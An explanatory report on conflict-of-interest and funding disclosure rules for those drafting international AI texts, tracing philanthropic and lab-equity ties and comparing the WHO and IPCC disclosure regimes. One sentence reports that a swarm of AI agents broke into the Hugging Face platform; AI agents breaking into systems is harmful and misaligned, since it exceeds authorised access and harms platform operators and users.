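# Conflict-of-interest and funding disclosure rules for the drafters of international AI texts

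## What a conflict of interest is, and what ties the drafters of AI texts have

Conflict-of-interest rules require the people who draft an official text to tell the body that appointed them what they or their employers could gain or lose from it. The World Health Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have had such rules for years, but they are recent in artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and international organisations now ask outside experts to write the codes and scientific reports they rely on. Some of these experts used to work for a lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Others receive salaries from nonprofits whose donors own shares in a lab.

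### The texts and who writes them

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) on 10 July 2025. It sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, so its wording directly affects costs for the labs that sign it. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the drafts, and companies, nonprofits and academics commented on them.

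The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. It summarises research and recommends no policy. According to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), its more than 30 writers had full discretion over the content, and its Chair, the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the text, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

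The United Nations Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body) worked in 2023 and 2024, and its members wrote recommendations on how the world should govern AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members assess the evidence for governments. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page names Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It also lists current employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

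### The terms, with an example

Suppose a town wants safety rules for the gas cookers on its market stalls and asks Marta, who ran a stall for ten years, to write them.

An interest is anything that Marta or her employer could gain or lose from the rules, such as pay, shares, a grant or a post. Marta has an interest because she still owns a quarter of a stall that her old partner runs. The climate panel's policy distinguishes interests from opinions, such as her conviction that gas is safer than charcoal.

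A conflict of interest is an interest that could impair a drafter's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could. Suppose Marta is drafting rules for a market where she owns a quarter of a food stall. Her conflict is actual if the rules would force the stall to buy a new cooker. It is potential if the stall sells only cold food but may start frying next year. It is perceived if she sold her share last winter but the other stallholders still suspect her of favouring her old partner. She may write excellent rules in any of these cases, and having a conflict is not evidence that she has done anything wrong.

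Marta lists the quarter share on her declaration of interests, a form for the town clerk. Such a form usually has a look-back period. If it covers the last three years, a stall that she gave up four years ago does not appear on it. Disclosure means making the interest known, whether to the clerk alone or to the public. The clerk may keep the form in a drawer or pin it to the notice board, so an empty notice board does not prove that Marta left the form blank.

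The clerk's next step is the management of interests. He may do nothing, ask a second person to check the clause on cookers, confine Marta to the clause on fire extinguishers, or find another drafter. Recusal is a narrower step, in which Marta leaves the room when cookers come up. It suits a committee that decides many separate cases, but it can leave someone drafting a short text on a single subject with very little to write.

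Funders of AI research use the same vocabulary. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* of Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, refers to actual, potential and perceived conflicts. Staff must keep a list of relevant financial interests and relationships, including those with close friends, prior employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can be disclosure to the other people approving the grant, an independent reviewer, or full recusal.

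### Funding ties

A funding tie can pass through several people and organizations. For example, a donor who owns shares in an AI lab gives money through a foundation. The foundation makes a grant to a nonprofit, the nonprofit pays a researcher, and a public body asks that researcher to help draft a text. The researcher owns no shares, but their salary depends on the next grant.

This could affect the text in two ways. The funder may dislike a passage and decline to renew the grant, or the researcher may fear that outcome. Even if nobody objects to the text, a fall in the lab's share price may shrink the donor's fortune and, with it, the nonprofit's budget. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, grantees had to give back money from its Future Fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes organisations that still have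 that episode in mind as they wait for gifts from the lab's staff.

A drafter's ties can favor light or strict rules, and the direction isn't always obvious. A donor who owns shares in an AI lab may gain from light rules, while a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities may gain work from strict ones. The same researcher can have ties to both.

Coefficient Giving is the largest documented case. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works through Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put Coefficient's giving so far at $7 billion, with $2 billion expected in 2026. In November 2025, Coefficient made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research,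 a nonprofit it had helped to start. After a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach.

The first link in this chain is Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, which he acquired by investing in its early funding rounds. The size of the stake is uncertain. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and a weak source, estimates it at 0.8 to 2.5 per cent of the company, or $3 billion to $9 billion at the January 2026 valuation, and reports that he moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. The range is too wide to trust for more than the order of magnitude.

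Coefficient's published policy does not cover this holding. It applies to team members, who may not trade in companies on a restricted list, and has no provision on what donors own. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith in an interview published in September 2026, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said he did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as the other players. Moskovitz's shares do not come up in the published interview.

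Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, both invests in AI companies and donates to AI safety groups. Fortune (2020) described him as an early backer of OpenAI and a donor to two institutes that studied the dangers of advanced AI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to nonprofits in the field. He has openly described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Critics have replied that an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it harder to speak out against the company later. This concern about Tallinn would apply more strongly to people whose salaries he pays.

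Omidyar Network (2024), the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, announced on 1 April 2024 that, alongside the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, it had bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the FTX bankruptcy. It said it hoped that "mission-aligned investors" would help to protect the company's priorities. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* gives a different count of just under 250,000 shares for $7.5 million, of which Omidyar Network paid $1.5 million. The two counts would agree if the smaller one covers Omidyar Network's portion alone, since a fifth of the money would buy a fifth of the shares, at about $30 each. In April 2026 Omidyar Network's website still explained why it had acquired the shares but did not make clear how many it had kept.

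In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) urged foundations to fund the prototype of a world body on AI. They estimated that private US foundations had granted more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. David Evan Harris had been a research manager at Meta and has advised the EU and the UN, and Anamitra Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network. Their biographies in the paper give both jobs, but Deb's does not mention the Anthropic shares that Omidyar Network had announced five months earlier. A reader who knows where an author works must still find out what the employer owns, and tracing such a holding takes one or two more steps when the author works for a grantee.

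### Past lab employment

People who leave an AI lab often keep a financial stake in it. Labs pay their staff partly in shares, or in options to buy shares, which become the employee's property in instalments, a process called vesting. Employees who leave normally keep what has vested. A researcher who moved to a university two years ago may therefore have more money in the lab than in anything else, although the term "former employee" suggests that the connection is over.

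Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, states that the stock had no previous public market. On 18 November the company priced its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two sessions later. A holder of 10,000 shares lost about $95,000 on paper between those two closes. Shareholders' financial interest in the company, once hard to value, now has a market price every trading day, and news about regulation can move that price.

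Anthropic's shares give their owners a financial stake but comparatively little control. An ordinary Class A share carries one vote, but a company of the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects the majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", which is close to the standard a public body might want for its drafters.

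Holders can sell their shares only in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported from the prospectus that directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, except the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further blocks can be sold from 15 December, and a much larger one of 1.7 billion shares after the annual results. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before the spring of 2027. The founders' restrictions can last up to a year. A public body that tells new drafters to sell their shares before starting may therefore be asking for a sale they cannot yet make.

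Holders who promise to give their shares away keep their interest in them until the gift is complete. The co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but Canelakes notes that the filing describes such pledges as voluntary and revocable. About half of the staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one pledged. Once a gift is complete, the interest passes to the recipient, which links past employment to funding because lab employees become the donors. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. The Next Web concluded that budgets for examining the labs will come to rise and fall with the labs' valuations. That forecast is plausible, but most of Coefficient's money has so far come from a Facebook fortune.

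A non-disparagement clause, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company, is harder to declare on a form than shares are. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic put concealed clauses of this kind into severance agreements and withdrew them only after the public had criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. The post is an opponent's account and does not establish how many people signed. A drafter under such a clause could not write freely about the company's safety record and, if the clause was itself confidential, could not explain why.

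A drafter's possible future jobs, including a return to a former employer, can also create a conflict of interest. The field is small, and people in it often change sides. The OpenAI Foundation hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead its work on disease, and Berger expects regulators to recruit from the nonprofits that Coefficient funds. A drafter who hopes for a job at a lab next year could hurt their chances by writing a text that the lab resents. A look-back period of any length would miss this interest, because it covers past ties and not jobs that have yet to be offered.

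### Why the experts have these ties

Much of the knowledge that drafters need comes from working on the most capable models, which the labs own. Outside the labs, philanthropy has paid for a good part of the expertise. Berger told Smith that research groups such as Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy, and that the government institutes set up to test AI have had trouble keeping staff. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim about Redwood at least fits the size of the grant. Coefficient acknowledges in its policy that its employees' close connections to grantees both supply useful context and create conflicts.

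This is a stronger reason to consult people with ties than to let them draft the text. Labs can comment on drafts of the Safety Report, but only its writers make the decisions. Many experts also come from universities, including most members of the UN Panel, but professors can hold company posts too. Silvio Savarese, who sits on the panel for Italy, is a professor at Stanford and chief scientist of the software company Salesforce.

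## The World Health Organization's rules after the swine flu dispute, 2009 to today

Public bodies relied on experts with industry ties long before they began writing about AI. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, needs influenza specialists to write its guidance, and many of them also work with the companies that make flu drugs and vaccines. Its current rules on such ties followed a dispute over the 2009 H1N1 influenza (swine flu) pandemic.

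### The secret committee and the 2004 guidance

The International Health Regulations, a treaty on diseases that cross borders, require WHO to take expert advice before declaring an international emergency. Margaret Chan, then its Director-General, consulted an Emergency Committee from April 2009 and declared a pandemic on 11 June. The declaration activated some contracts under which governments had agreed in advance to buy vaccine, so it was worth a great deal to the manufacturers. WHO named only the committee's chair, the Australian professor John Mackenzie. The other members had signed confidentiality agreements and could not confirm that they belonged to it.

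A year later the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published a joint investigation, *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), which dealt mainly with the guidelines on vaccines and antiviral drugs that WHO had issued in 2004. Fred Hayden wrote the annex on antivirals, which advised countries that planned to use these drugs to stockpile them in advance. He confirmed that Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, who wrote the other two annexes, had received money from Roche and from GlaxoSmithKline, which made the rival drug Relenza. Both had declared these ties in medical journals, but WHO did not mention them in the guidelines.

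The three experts may well have declared their interests to WHO. Hayden said that the experts had filled out declarations for the 2002 meeting where the work began, and the other two replied that WHO requires such forms. Cohen and Carter asked to see the forms, but Chan's office refused. Under WHO rules published in 2003, people with a conflict should stay out of the work it affected, and the Director-General's office could release declarations if someone questioned a meeting's objectivity. The investigation therefore showed that WHO had not disclosed the interests to the public, but could not show whether WHO had managed them.

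Cohen and Carter also found that WHO had prepared its 1999 pandemic plan with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza, whose entire budget came from Roche and other manufacturers of flu medicines. WHO credited the group in the small print but did not mention its funders, so a reader would have taken the group for an association of academics.

Chan (2010), in *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ*, denied that commercial interests had entered her decisions "for one second". She wrote that she had withheld the committee members' names to protect them from commercial and other pressure, and would release the names when the committee finished its work. She agreed that WHO needed stricter rules on dealing with industry. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010), WHO also expressed regret for not listing its advisers' industry connections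 in the 2004 guidance.

Chan's reason for secrecy has some merit, since a company cannot lobby people it cannot identify. But secrecy does not remove ties that members already have, and it shifted suspicion onto others. David Salisbury chaired WHO's standing group of vaccine advisers, whose names and interests were public. He told Cohen and Carter that journalists had abused its members over decisions the group had not made.

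WHO published the names in August 2010. Its *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists 14 members and one adviser, and six of the 15 had declared interests. Monto had consulted for five drug companies, for less than $10,000 each, and his research unit had a grant from the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur. John Wood's laboratory, part of a British public institute, did contract research for several manufacturers. The adviser, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, had consulted for three companies until 2007. WHO had disclosed these interests to the other members and judged that none of them justified excluding anyone, even partially.

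Outsiders can't easily check a summary of this kind. GlaxoSmithKline's published figures show that it paid Monto $3,000 in speaker's fees in the last three quarters of 2009. WHO's summary mentions consultancies for the company but no speaker's fees. Monto may have declared the fees and WHO may have counted them as consultancy, but only someone who has seen his declaration form could tell.

### What the review committee found

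Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the committee that reviewed WHO's conduct. In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the committee reported no malfeasance and no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions. It had interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives and had full access to WHO's internal documents. It also noted that WHO had delayed declaring a pandemic until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which counts against the claim that WHO was favouring companies that were waiting for the declaration.

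The review's independence was open to question at first. Cohen and Carter reported that 13 of its 29 members were on the roster from which WHO picks emergency committees, and that one member, Mackenzie, chaired the Emergency Committee. He and another Emergency Committee member, Anthony Evans, were among four people who resigned from the review before it ended. An appendix to the final report gives the remaining members' declarations of interest.

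Fineberg's committee was much more critical of the procedures. WHO usually named its experts only at the end of a meeting, which did little harm when the meeting lasted a day. But the Emergency Committee served for more than a year, and keeping its members' names secret fed the suspicion that WHO had something to hide. Fineberg's committee also judged that WHO had lacked sufficiently robust and open procedures for conflicts of interest and had not managed the Emergency Committee's potential conflicts in time.

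The committee recommended that WHO publish members' names, backgrounds and relationships when they were proposed, and let the public comment while they served a probationary period. It also recommended that WHO set clear standards for disqualifying people and for making exceptions, and appoint an ethics officer. The committee accepted that discussions had to stay confidential so that experts could speak candidly, and concluded that this made openness about appointments more important.

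### What an expert must declare

WHO revised its conflict-of-interest policy in 2014. It lowered the threshold for a significant financial interest from $10,000 to $5,000 and allowed the public to comment on proposed experts (*Information Note 22/2014*). It also moved responsibility for the policy from the legal office to the Office of Compliance, Risk Management and Ethics.

The general form dates from 25 September 2014, and WHO (2014) gives the same date for the accompanying code of conduct. WHO's *Call for Experts* for an advisory group on emergency exercises, with a deadline of 3 April 2026, still required applicants to send a signed declaration. The figures below come from the 2014 form.

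| Interest related to the subject | Period covered | Minimum value |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and consulting | Past 4 years | None |
| Research grants and other research funding | Past 4 years | None |
| Equipment, paid travel and other support in kind | Past 4 years | Over $1,000 overall |
| Shares, options and business interests | Current | Over $5,000 overall |
| Patents and other intellectual property | Current | None |
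| Expert testimony, or a post defending a position | Past 3 years | None |
| Work for or funding from the tobacco industry, on any subject | Past 4 years | None |

WHO's guidelines for staff who handle declarations of interests require a declaration from anyone who advises in a personal capacity on recommendations, standards or policies, or who assesses a product. This includes committee members, temporary advisers and peer reviewers, whether or not WHO pays them. Observers and people who speak for a company, a government or a nonprofit are exempt because the other participants know whom they represent, but they lose the exemption if WHO invites them as independent experts instead. For clinical and public health guidelines, WHO's staff manual goes further and requires a declaration from any outsider who takes part in any capacity.

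The $5,000 threshold applies to investments, not income. An expert who earned $300 from a drug company three years ago must declare it, while one with $4,000 in its shares need not declare them. Experts may leave out pension funds and other broadly diversified funds that they do not control. On the form, the threshold applies to investments "overall", but in the accompanying guidance it applies to the holding in any single company, so it is slightly unclear whether someone with $3,000 in each of two vaccine makers must declare the shares. If an expert does not state the value of an interest, WHO assumes that the interest is significant.

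Shares that an expert sold last month do not count as a current investment. WHO (2020) closed this gap for vaccine advisers with a separate form, on which they must also declare shares and patents that they or their close relatives owned at any time in the past four years. The threshold is again $5,000.

On WHO's general form, "you" includes the expert's spouse or partner and children, so an expert must list a husband's salary from a manufacturer under employment. Experts must also report if they know the outcome could help or harm others close to them, such as siblings, adult children, colleagues or their own department. The guidelines add parents and employers to this list. An expert must therefore declare an employer's interest if aware of it, but has no duty to investigate.

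The four-year look-back period also limits what WHO treats as a conflict. Under the guidelines, expired interests do not count, nor do possible future ones, such as a job the expert hopes to get. In the form's final question, WHO invites experts to mention anything else in their background that others might see as affecting their independence. An expert could list a consultancy that ended six years ago there, but staff would normally class it as insignificant.

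### Research grants and non-commercial funders

Researchers must declare grants to themselves and to their research unit, with no minimum amount, and state who paid, how much, for what subject, and what part they had in the work. Under WHO's definitions, the funder can be a company or a governmental, international or non-profit organisation "with an interest related to the subject". A research institution that gets much of its money from companies with such an interest counts as a commercial entity. The influenza group behind the 1999 plan would fit that definition.

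A grant from a foundation is harder to classify. The expert has to decide whether the foundation has an interest in the subject, and the form has no instruction to check what its donors own. One researcher might declare a foundation grant because the donor holds shares in an affected company, while a colleague with the same grant might leave it out in good faith. The guidelines also list research support from the private sector, but not from foundations, among the interests that WHO staff must make public. The list only gives examples, so staff can still publish a foundation grant.

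WHO applies a simpler rule to the money for the guidelines themselves and accepts none from commercial entities.

### Who examines the form, and what can follow

Experts should submit the form four weeks before the work begins, and no later than two weeks before. The staff member responsible for the meeting usually reads it first and compares it with the expert's CV. If an interest looks potentially significant, the staff member discusses it with the head of the unit and technical colleagues. They must weigh how far the interest could influence the expert against the safeguards available, and they may consider whether anyone else has the same expertise. A specialist in a very rare disease might therefore stay on a panel that a diabetes specialist with the same ties would have to leave. WHO also suggests imagining how a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" would see the matter.

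If the unit finds no significant interest, the expert takes part without restriction. Otherwise it has three options:

- The expert participates fully, and WHO discloses the interest to the other participants and in the published report. The guidelines recommend this for relatively minor interests.
- The expert misses the part of the meeting that touches the interest, or the decision on the recommendations, or both. WHO again publishes the interest.
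- The expert takes no part at all. The unit must consult a more senior official before deciding on this.

WHO excludes anyone who refuses to complete the form. An expert who cannot reveal the details of an interest, perhaps because of a duty of confidence to a client, must at least state that a conflict may exist, and WHO may then exclude them. Under the guidelines, staff should also choose a chair with no real or perceived conflict and aim for a majority of members without one.

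The weak point is that the unit seeking the expert's help also decides whether the expert is too conflicted to give it, and needs to consult the ethics office only when in doubt. Even before the 2014 revision, the guidelines gave the first review to the person responsible for the meeting, according to an earlier version reproduced in KEI's *WHO Conflict of Interest Guidelines*. The revision did strengthen the duty to record each decision and its reasons in writing, so that someone could later check the unit's judgement.

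### What the public sees

Before the first meeting of an advisory body that develops standards, the unit must publish the proposed members' names and short biographies and give the public at least two weeks to send in information about the members' interests or biases. If a comment reveals something relevant, the expert amends the form and the unit assesses it again. WHO's *Public notice and comment* page for a guideline on ultra-processed foods describes the group's membership as provisional for this reason. Senior officials can ask for a waiver, and the Director-General's office decides whether to grant it.

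This is only part of what Fineberg's committee recommended. The committee wanted WHO to publish candidates' relationships as well as their backgrounds, but the required notice contains biographies of up to 200 words, written by the experts themselves. Members of the public can point out an undeclared consultancy only if they already know about it, and they cannot see whether the expert has declared it.

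The completed form is confidential, and staff keep it for at least ten years in a locked cabinet or password-protected folder. The climate panel also keeps its forms confidential. WHO publishes a summary with the final text, often in general terms such as "significant shareholding" in a named company. According to the form, WHO will publish a summary of all declarations, but the guidelines require publication only of interests that led to conditions or partial exclusion. Some units follow the form's broader rule. For example, WHO's annex *Declarations of interests* names each contributor to a guideline, including those who declared nothing.

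If someone questions the objectivity of the work, the Director-General can still release the contents of an expert's form after consulting the expert, provided that release would serve WHO's interests. Chan's office had a similar power in 2010 and declined to use it.

### How well WHO follows the rules

*Declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined 176 guidelines that WHO's internal review committee had approved between 2007 and 2016. Of these, 157 (89 per cent) reported on the interests of outside contributors. In 75 of the 157, WHO stated that nobody had a conflict, and in 57 it reported at least one. In the remaining 25, WHO mentioned that it had collected declarations but not whether it had found any conflicts.

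Of the 57 guidelines with conflicts, 45 (79 per cent) described how WHO had managed them. Most often, in 34 guidelines, WHO kept the person out of discussing or drafting the recommendations. In 14, some contributors only had to disclose their interest. Research support was the most common type of conflict, ahead of personal payments. Wang and colleagues also found that only 90 of the 157 guidelines explained who had assessed the declarations and by what criteria. WHO did not name the funders of 48 guidelines, so readers could not confirm that these had no commercial funding.

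The figures compare well with those for other publishers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which 65 per cent of the guidelines in a large American database reported declarations. Their own study was not wholly independent, because co-author Susan Norris worked for WHO and had prepared the second edition of its handbook for guideline development. However, two other people extracted the data.

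*Using RIGHT (Reporting Items for Practice Guidelines in Healthcare)*, a 2020 study, gives higher figures. WHO reportedly obtained declarations from all contributors to 177 guidelines, or 97 per cent of the sample. Contributors to 140 of them had conflicts, and 122 of those guidelines (87 per cent) described how WHO had managed the conflicts. Reporting may have improved, but the much larger number of guidelines with conflicts suggests that the two teams counted differently.

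Both teams worked from what WHO had published, so they could establish that a guideline contained a statement about interests, but not whether the experts had declared everything or the unit had judged those interests correctly. They sampled only guidelines, so their results do not show how WHO has handled the interests of its emergency committee members since 2010.

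## The climate panel writes a conflict-of-interest policy, 2010 to 2011

The IPCC, founded in 1988 to assess research on climate change, worked for more than twenty years without disclosure forms like those WHO had for its influenza experts. Its authors are volunteers, led by a Bureau of scientists elected by governments. Three working groups write the reports, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. Government delegates then approve each summary in plenary, a check that the UN Panel on AI does not have.

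### The chair's outside roles and the 2010 review

In late 2009 newspapers suggested that the IPCC's chair, the Indian engineer and economist Rajendra Pachauri, had taken money for advising companies such as Toyota and Credit Suisse. According to SEJ's *Climate Chief Cleared Over Payments* (2010), the accountants KPMG found that all the payments had gone to his employer, the nonprofit research institute TERI, which had commissioned the audit. Inside Climate News' *IPCC Head Pachauri’s Financial Dealings Spotless, Review Concludes* reports that, besides his salary of £45,000 a year, Pachauri had received at most about £2,200 over 21 months. The Sunday Telegraph apologised and retracted its article, according to National Geographic's *Pachauri Reflects on Cancun, Upcoming IPCC Reports on Renewable Energy, Extreme Weather*.

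KPMG had established that Pachauri was not enriching himself. But companies had paid his employer, and the IPCC had no rule for deciding whether those payments created a conflict of interest.

Errors in the IPCC's 2007 report, including one about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting, had damaged confidence in its procedures. On 10 March 2010, Pachauri and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review those procedures, according to SCNAT's *Evaluation of the procedures to conduct IPCC assessment reports*.

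The review appeared that August as the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments*. Its committee did not investigate the claims about Pachauri, which lay outside its mandate. It found that the IPCC's secretariat staff followed the ethics codes of the UN agencies that employed them, while the chair, the authors and the working groups' support staff had no conflict-of-interest policy. The lack of a policy was common at the time. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment and the Global Biodiversity Assessment, two similar international projects, also had no such rules for their authors.

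The committee recommended a "rigorous conflict-of-interest policy" for everyone directly involved in preparing reports. It offered the US National Research Council's policy as a model and suggested that one senior official read the forms and make the decisions.

An IPCC task group drafted the policy in early 2011 and gave its reasons in a background paper, *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011). The group dropped the option of voluntary disclosure because most governments that commented, and every Bureau member who did, wanted a mandatory rule. It also proposed that five outside specialists in conflicts of interest judge the difficult cases, to make these decisions somewhat independent of the IPCC.

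Governments adopted the policy in May 2011 without the outside committee. According to IPCC (2011), they decided in November that the IPCC's elected leaders would judge cases together with two lawyers from its parent agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. Three outside experts could give advice on request. By 2016, the procedures no longer included this advisory group.

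### The Greenpeace author

In the same week of May 2011 the IPCC published the summary of a report on renewable energy. It opened its press release by stating that renewables could meet close to 80 per cent of the world's energy needs by mid-century. The full report followed in June, and readers traced the figure to the most optimistic of 164 scenarios. That scenario came from work by Greenpeace and a renewable energy trade body. Sven Teske, Greenpeace's renewable energy director, was the lead author of that work and a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed it.

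The environmental writer Mark Lynas objected that campaigners should not join author teams and review their own work. In the post that Nelson (2011) reproduced in *Warmist Mark Lynas*, he added that there was also a commercial conflict, since the renewables industry stood to benefit. He told The Scientist (2011) that the appearance of a conflict was what mattered, not proof of one. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Pachauri had written a foreword to a version of the Greenpeace study.

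Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011) agreed that the press release had given one scenario undue prominence, but found no evidence that Greenpeace had dictated the conclusion. The scenario had passed peer review at a journal. Teske was one of the chapter's nine lead authors, and another came from the Petroleum Corporation of Jamaica. Teske was not listed among the summary's 42 authors.

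Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group responsible, defended the appointment in *Different views ensure IPCC balance*. He cited the US National Academy of Sciences' rule that reviewing one's own work is generally not a conflict when it is only part of a wider body of material. He also wrote that the team as a whole, rather than any one author, had chosen the scenario as one of four to examine in depth. This does not quite answer Lynas, who had asked whether Teske took part in that choice. Recusal would have removed the doubt, but Edenhofer's working group was still designing its interim rules on conflicts.

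The working group on physical science already had such rules. Under its October 2010 guidance, a lead author had a conflict of interest if they sat on the board of an advocacy group or issued a press release that prejudged the assessment. Teske's case is close to both examples but matches neither. He was a Greenpeace employee rather than a board member. Greenpeace's *New IPCC report reveals* (2011) quoted him as both its director and an IPCC lead author, but it came out after the authors had finished.

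Critics also doubted that the new policy would take effect in time. Pachauri had told The Economist that it would be unfair to impose it on authors already selected for the next report, due in 2013 and 2014, according to Climate Audit's *Pachauri* (2011). In *Why IPCC Has Lost Trust*, Pielke (2011) took this to mean that nothing would happen until after 2014. But the November decision gave Bureau members three months to submit forms. Authors stayed under their working groups' interim rules for a time, but by March 2013 the working groups were reporting to the new committee and pressing their authors for fuller forms.

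### What the policy covers

The version in force, IPCC (2024), still uses the 2011 definition of a conflict. The policy covers the IPCC's leaders, the coordinating lead authors and lead authors responsible for the chapters, the review editors who check that authors deal with comments, and the working groups' professional staff. Contributing authors, who supply material but do not decide the text, are exempt.

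Under the policy, a conflict of interest is any current professional, financial or other interest that could "significantly impair the individual's objectivity" or "create an unfair advantage for any person or organization". An author can meet the second condition without being biased. For example, an author who advises a battery manufacturer could write a fair chapter and still give her client an advantage, because she learns from the drafts which technologies the report will rate highly, a year before the client's competitors find out.

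IPCC authors must declare any circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity. The IPCC calls this a potential conflict of interest, though most other bodies would call it a perceived conflict.

Unlike WHO's form, the policy has no look-back period. It excludes past interests that "have expired, no longer exist, and cannot reasonably affect current behavior". All three conditions appear to be necessary, so a former employee who still holds the company's shares would have to declare them. An author must also declare any job they have applied for, but not one they might apply for later.

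### What authors declare

The first form, from 2011, had three yes-or-no questions and a note that financial interests under $10,000 would not usually count as significant. The form in IPCC (2016) had nine headings and kept the $10,000 threshold for support in kind and for miscellaneous financial interests. The 2024 revision, for the current assessment cycle, merged many of the sub-questions and removed the threshold.

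Authors now give details of:

- positions with other bodies related to climate science
- pay from employment or consulting
- research grants, speaking fees, paid travel and other support
- investments, except diversified funds that they do not control
- patents and other intellectual property
- expert testimony that they are giving for a company or other organisation
- editorial posts, government functions and seats on boards, including those of advocacy groups
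- any other financial interest that an outsider might see as a conflict
- anything else relevant, such as who pays for their travel to IPCC meetings

The guidance for the form goes further on funding ties than WHO's does. Authors must also declare the relevant interests of their employers and of "sponsoring or funding entities" if those interests could appear to influence them unduly. A researcher funded by a foundation that owns shares in a solar company would therefore have to declare the shares, at least if she knew about them. It is less clear whether she would have to declare shares owned by the foundation's donor.

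### Who decides, and what stays secret

The bureau of each working group examines its authors' forms before the authors start work. The Conflict of Interest Committee, made up of the elected leaders and the two lawyers, examines Bureau candidates' forms before the election. Candidates cannot stand for election if they have a conflict that the committee cannot resolve. Authors and Bureau members report changes every year, and promptly report any that arise in between.

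When the examiners see a possible conflict, they must discuss it with the person and look for a way to resolve it. The policy's two examples are selling the interest and recusal from the discussions or decisions it affects. Authors can ask the committee to review a working group's decision, and the Bureau can review the committee's decisions. Nobody may judge their own case. Authors should avoid approving a text on a government's behalf if they helped write it.

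The committee also examines its own members' forms. In 2015 some members were candidates in an election and were due to examine their rivals' forms. They left those forms to colleagues on the outside experts' advice.

If a conflict cannot be resolved, the person is normally excluded. In exceptional circumstances, the committee can let an author continue if the author makes a "unique contribution" and the IPCC can manage the conflict so that it does not harm the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception. This exception does not apply to the IPCC's leaders.

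Everything else is confidential, including the forms, the committee's deliberations and its decisions about individuals. The secretariat keeps the records for five years after the assessment cycle ends and then destroys them. The public can see an author's affiliation but gets no summary of interests like those in many WHO guidelines.

### Holding a view and having an interest

The InterAcademy Council had advised that a conflict must be "something more than a strong view or bias". Paragraph 12 of the policy applies this advice, defining bias as a point of view "that is strongly held regarding a particular issue or set of issues". Bias among authors "can and should be managed through the selection of a balance of perspectives". For a conflict of interest, the person must be able to obtain "a direct and material gain" from what an IPCC report concludes. An author who sincerely holds an opinion,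 and would get no personal benefit if the report agreed with it, has no conflict.

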